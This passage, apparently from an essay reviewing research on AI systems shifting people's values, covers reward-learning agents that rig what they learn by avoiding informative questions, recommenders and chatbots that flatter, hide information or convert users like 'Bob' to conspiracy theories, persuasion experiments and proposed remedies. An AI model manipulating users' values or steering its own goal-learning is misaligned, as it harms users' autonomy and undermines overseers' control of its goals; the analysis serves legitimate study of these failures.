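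| Every set of values she could come to hold | Often the AI may only do nothing |

Bob's case shows why it is risky to add up satisfaction moment by moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 by his original values, but each later one scores +100 by his new values, so from the third onwards the AI does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training is closer to using a person's values at the end, because people rate answers after reading them. This may partly explain why chatbots flatter users or hide information from them.

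Making the AI plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It removes the reward for persuading people slowly, but it can also keep the AI from accounting for the later downsides of influence. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention at first but eventually loses trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead uses it even though one that planned further would avoid it.

Whether the AI has influenced someone depends on a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's values develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop if the AI did nothing. Like the no-decision baseline for harm, this baseline does not count neglect. An AI that watched Bob slide into conspiracy theories on his own, and could easily have helped him, would not count as having influenced him.

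The mathematics also can't show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose the AI gives music lessons to a child who hates them but will be glad of them as an adult. The formal structure could be exactly the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve. If so, designers can't find the right objective by studying the model and must judge which changes in a person are for the better.

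The examples prove that each objective can fail, not that it usually does. They also assume that the AI knows people's values and how those values change. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even without uncertainty about the facts.

### An AI that chooses what it learns

In practice an AI has to find out what people value, and it may influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while already pursuing it. The paper's example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking is easier, so success as a banker scores 10 and success as a doctor scores 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, and so chooses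 its goal while seeming to learn it.

Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable because the agent can push it towards an easier goal. An agent that learns this way may even accept a sure loss. If asking the mother meant losing one point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her and score 9 as a banker, even though asking the father would avoid the loss.

They call a process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change what it will learn on average. An agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a win by white is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, since losing on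 purpose is much easier than winning.

Only a stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends entirely on facts about the world that the agent merely discovers. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent or go straight to a pile of money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned to avoid them. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and expected a score of 4.9. Its score under the goal both parents would have given it was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. Telling an AI to follow people's answers is therefore not enough, because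 it may avoid asking when it predicts an answer that is hard to satisfy.

### Evidence that AI systems shift opinions

These models assume that an AI can change what people value. So far, experiments have mostly shown that AI systems can change people's opinions on particular questions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

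Compared with the control group, elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI systems. The AI advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

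In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of this had faded by September 2026, when the researchers again surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

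Even the 1.9 points don't show that anybody's values changed. A person can change her mind about a housing policy because she has learned something about housing, while still caring about the same things. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked, usually for about 15 minutes, to systems instructed to persuade them. Someone who consults the same assistant every day for years might change far more, or might learn to discount what it tells her. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

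Earlier experiments have similar limits. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another experiment, from 2024, short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few people would object to this change, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

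Still, the results matter for how designers measure values. If an AI discussed a subject with people and then immediately asked what they wanted, it would record opinions it had moved by about 13 points, and most of that movement would later disappear. It would be safer to ask people who hadn't recently discussed the subject with the system, or to wait several months.

### From one person to a whole population

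Later writers have extended the problem from one user to a society. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a loop in which an AI learns people's beliefs, repeats them, and then learns the beliefs it has reinforced. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its views partly reflect her own, so she counts the same evidence twice.

In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate some quantity. Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how far each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

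(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, this happens whenever both levels of trust are above 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that the model leaves out forces such as fact-checking. The model also concerns beliefs that can be true or false. If people's values converged in the same way, no measurement would show that they had gone wrong.

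Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases variety grew over time. These records fit the hypothesis, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in what people used ChatGPT for.

Tomašev and colleagues model values rather than beliefs. Each person in their population has an assistant that keeps an estimate of her values. The assistant pulls her values towards that estimate, which reflects her past. Meanwhile, circumstances change and call for different values, as when a population ages.

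Suppose the values that suit the circumstances shift by v at each step, people adjust to them at rate w, the assistant pulls with strength α, and it updates its estimate at rate λ. If we ignore random changes and let everyone's values move together, the equations imply that people end up behind their circumstances by a steady distance of

v(1 + α/λ) / w.

Without assistants the distance would be v/w. An assistant that pulls as fast as it learns (α = λ) doubles it, and with one that never updated its estimate, the distance would keep growing. The assistants hold people back by serving the values people used to have, even though nobody in the model tries to manipulate anyone. The result depends on the assumption that some values suit the circumstances best, and Tomašev and colleagues allow that it can be right to resist what one's society rewards.

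### What each remedy costs

Writers have suggested at least four ways to avoid this circularity. Each one determines which values count independently of the values the AI's policy actually produces.

The simplest approach is to use people's values as they stood before deployment. If V₀ stands for those values, the AI follows best(V₀), which doesn't depend on what the AI does later. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't change.

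An AI that serves the values people held at one fixed time also preserves their mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the values of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns after he might have begun to question them. Similarly, a system built to serve the values of American voters in 1788 would probably have defended slavery. Updating the values every few years may not help, because a person whose values the system has kept from changing will endorse the same ones again.

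Old values may also fit badly in a world the AI has changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that words such as "honesty" and "fairness" change meaning once AI systems write much of what people read and take part in markets. Serving a person's old values can still change the person. An AI that served Derek's original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, and he would lose 10 units per step by the values he would then hold.

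A second remedy is to use the values people would have had without the AI's influence. Those values could still change as people learned from experience and from each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the agent pursues the goal that somebody would have written in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have held.

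However, the values people would have had without the AI are not always better. Advertisers, demagogues and bad luck would have shaped them too, and the AI could do nothing to improve them. They also become harder to estimate as the years pass. After 50 years, a superintelligence would still be serving the wishes people might have had without it, even if the actual people wanted something else.

If several companies each discounted only their own system's influence, each would treat the others' influence as natural, much as each of the two polluting towns took the other's waste for granted. The designers could avoid this by treating all AI systems as a single system, but they would then need to know what people would value in a world with no AI.

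The designers also have to define what would have happened otherwise. In the grid experiment, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the agent would have gone to the mother by default, which made her answer the correct one whenever the parents disagreed. The researchers, rather than the agent, therefore decided which parent's answer counted. They acknowledge that an uninfluenceable process requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable.

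Another problem with both remedies is that they leave out V(P), the values people end up with. In the case of the 100 workers, they therefore cannot distinguish a population that comes to love coaching from one that comes to hate it.

A third remedy allows the AI to change people's values only in ways they would endorse beforehand. Bob would refuse to become a conspiracy theorist, and a smoker might welcome help in losing the desire to smoke. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to represent this rule, because its reward functions score what the AI does and don't separately include a person's wishes about how she changes. They suggest adding such wishes to the model.

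Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up that suggestion. They propose that an AI should try to improve people's lives within limits on how it may change their preferences. One limit concerns conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as her immediate wants and her lasting commitments. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, limits how far she may regret the whole course of events. But they judge her regret by the preferences she has at the end, so a contented believer like Bob would meet this limit. They therefore also need limits on manipulation and a requirement that people's beliefs stay grounded in evidence.

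Asking people beforehand avoids that problem, but they are poor judges of some changes until they have gone through them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that certain experiences transform a person in ways she can't know in advance. People also seldom agree beforehand to a change that would show them to have been wrong. For example, a slaveholder in 1788 would have had to agree to become someone who condemned him for owning slaves.

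It would be better to ask people which ways of changing their minds they accept, without asking them to approve the result. The slaveholder might have agreed that he should hear from the people he enslaved. Most people would accept being persuaded by accurate information and object to being persuaded by lies. But an AI chooses which accurate information to give and in what order, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. For this rule to work, someone other than the AI would have to check what it tells people.

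The fourth and strictest remedy lets the AI follow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values people could come to hold. Among those, it must choose one that no other permitted policy beats by some values while at least matching it by all the rest. Doing nothing fails this second requirement whenever a permitted policy is better by some set of values, so Kanwal and Tran are not quite right to object that it always passes the test. But if people's possible values differ enough, doing nothing will be the only policy that passes.

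Suppose the 100 people would rate life without the AI at 5 whatever their values. In the case where they adapt, they rate the policy they have lived under at 8 and the other at 2. Each policy is worse than doing nothing by one set of values, so the rule requires the AI to do nothing, although people would have been happy with either policy. The rule also requires the AI to do nothing in the case where they tire, when they rate the policy they have lived under at 2 and the other at 8. In that case, doing nothing spares them a policy they would have regretted.

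The test also depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose it could only coach people, and people who had never had the AI also liked the idea of coaching. Coaching would then pass. But it would fail if the AI could also do people's work for them, because people who had lived in leisure would object to coaching, even if the AI was never going to give anyone a life of leisure. In the same way, adding a policy that nobody wanted gave group Z a vote on the other two policies.

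A sensible compromise would reserve the strict test for changes that people couldn't reverse, and otherwise let the AI influence them in ways they had accepted beforehand. This would permit music lessons and arguments about housing policy. But it is hard to say when a change is reversible, because Bob could give up his conspiracy theories at any time but wouldn't want to once he believed them.
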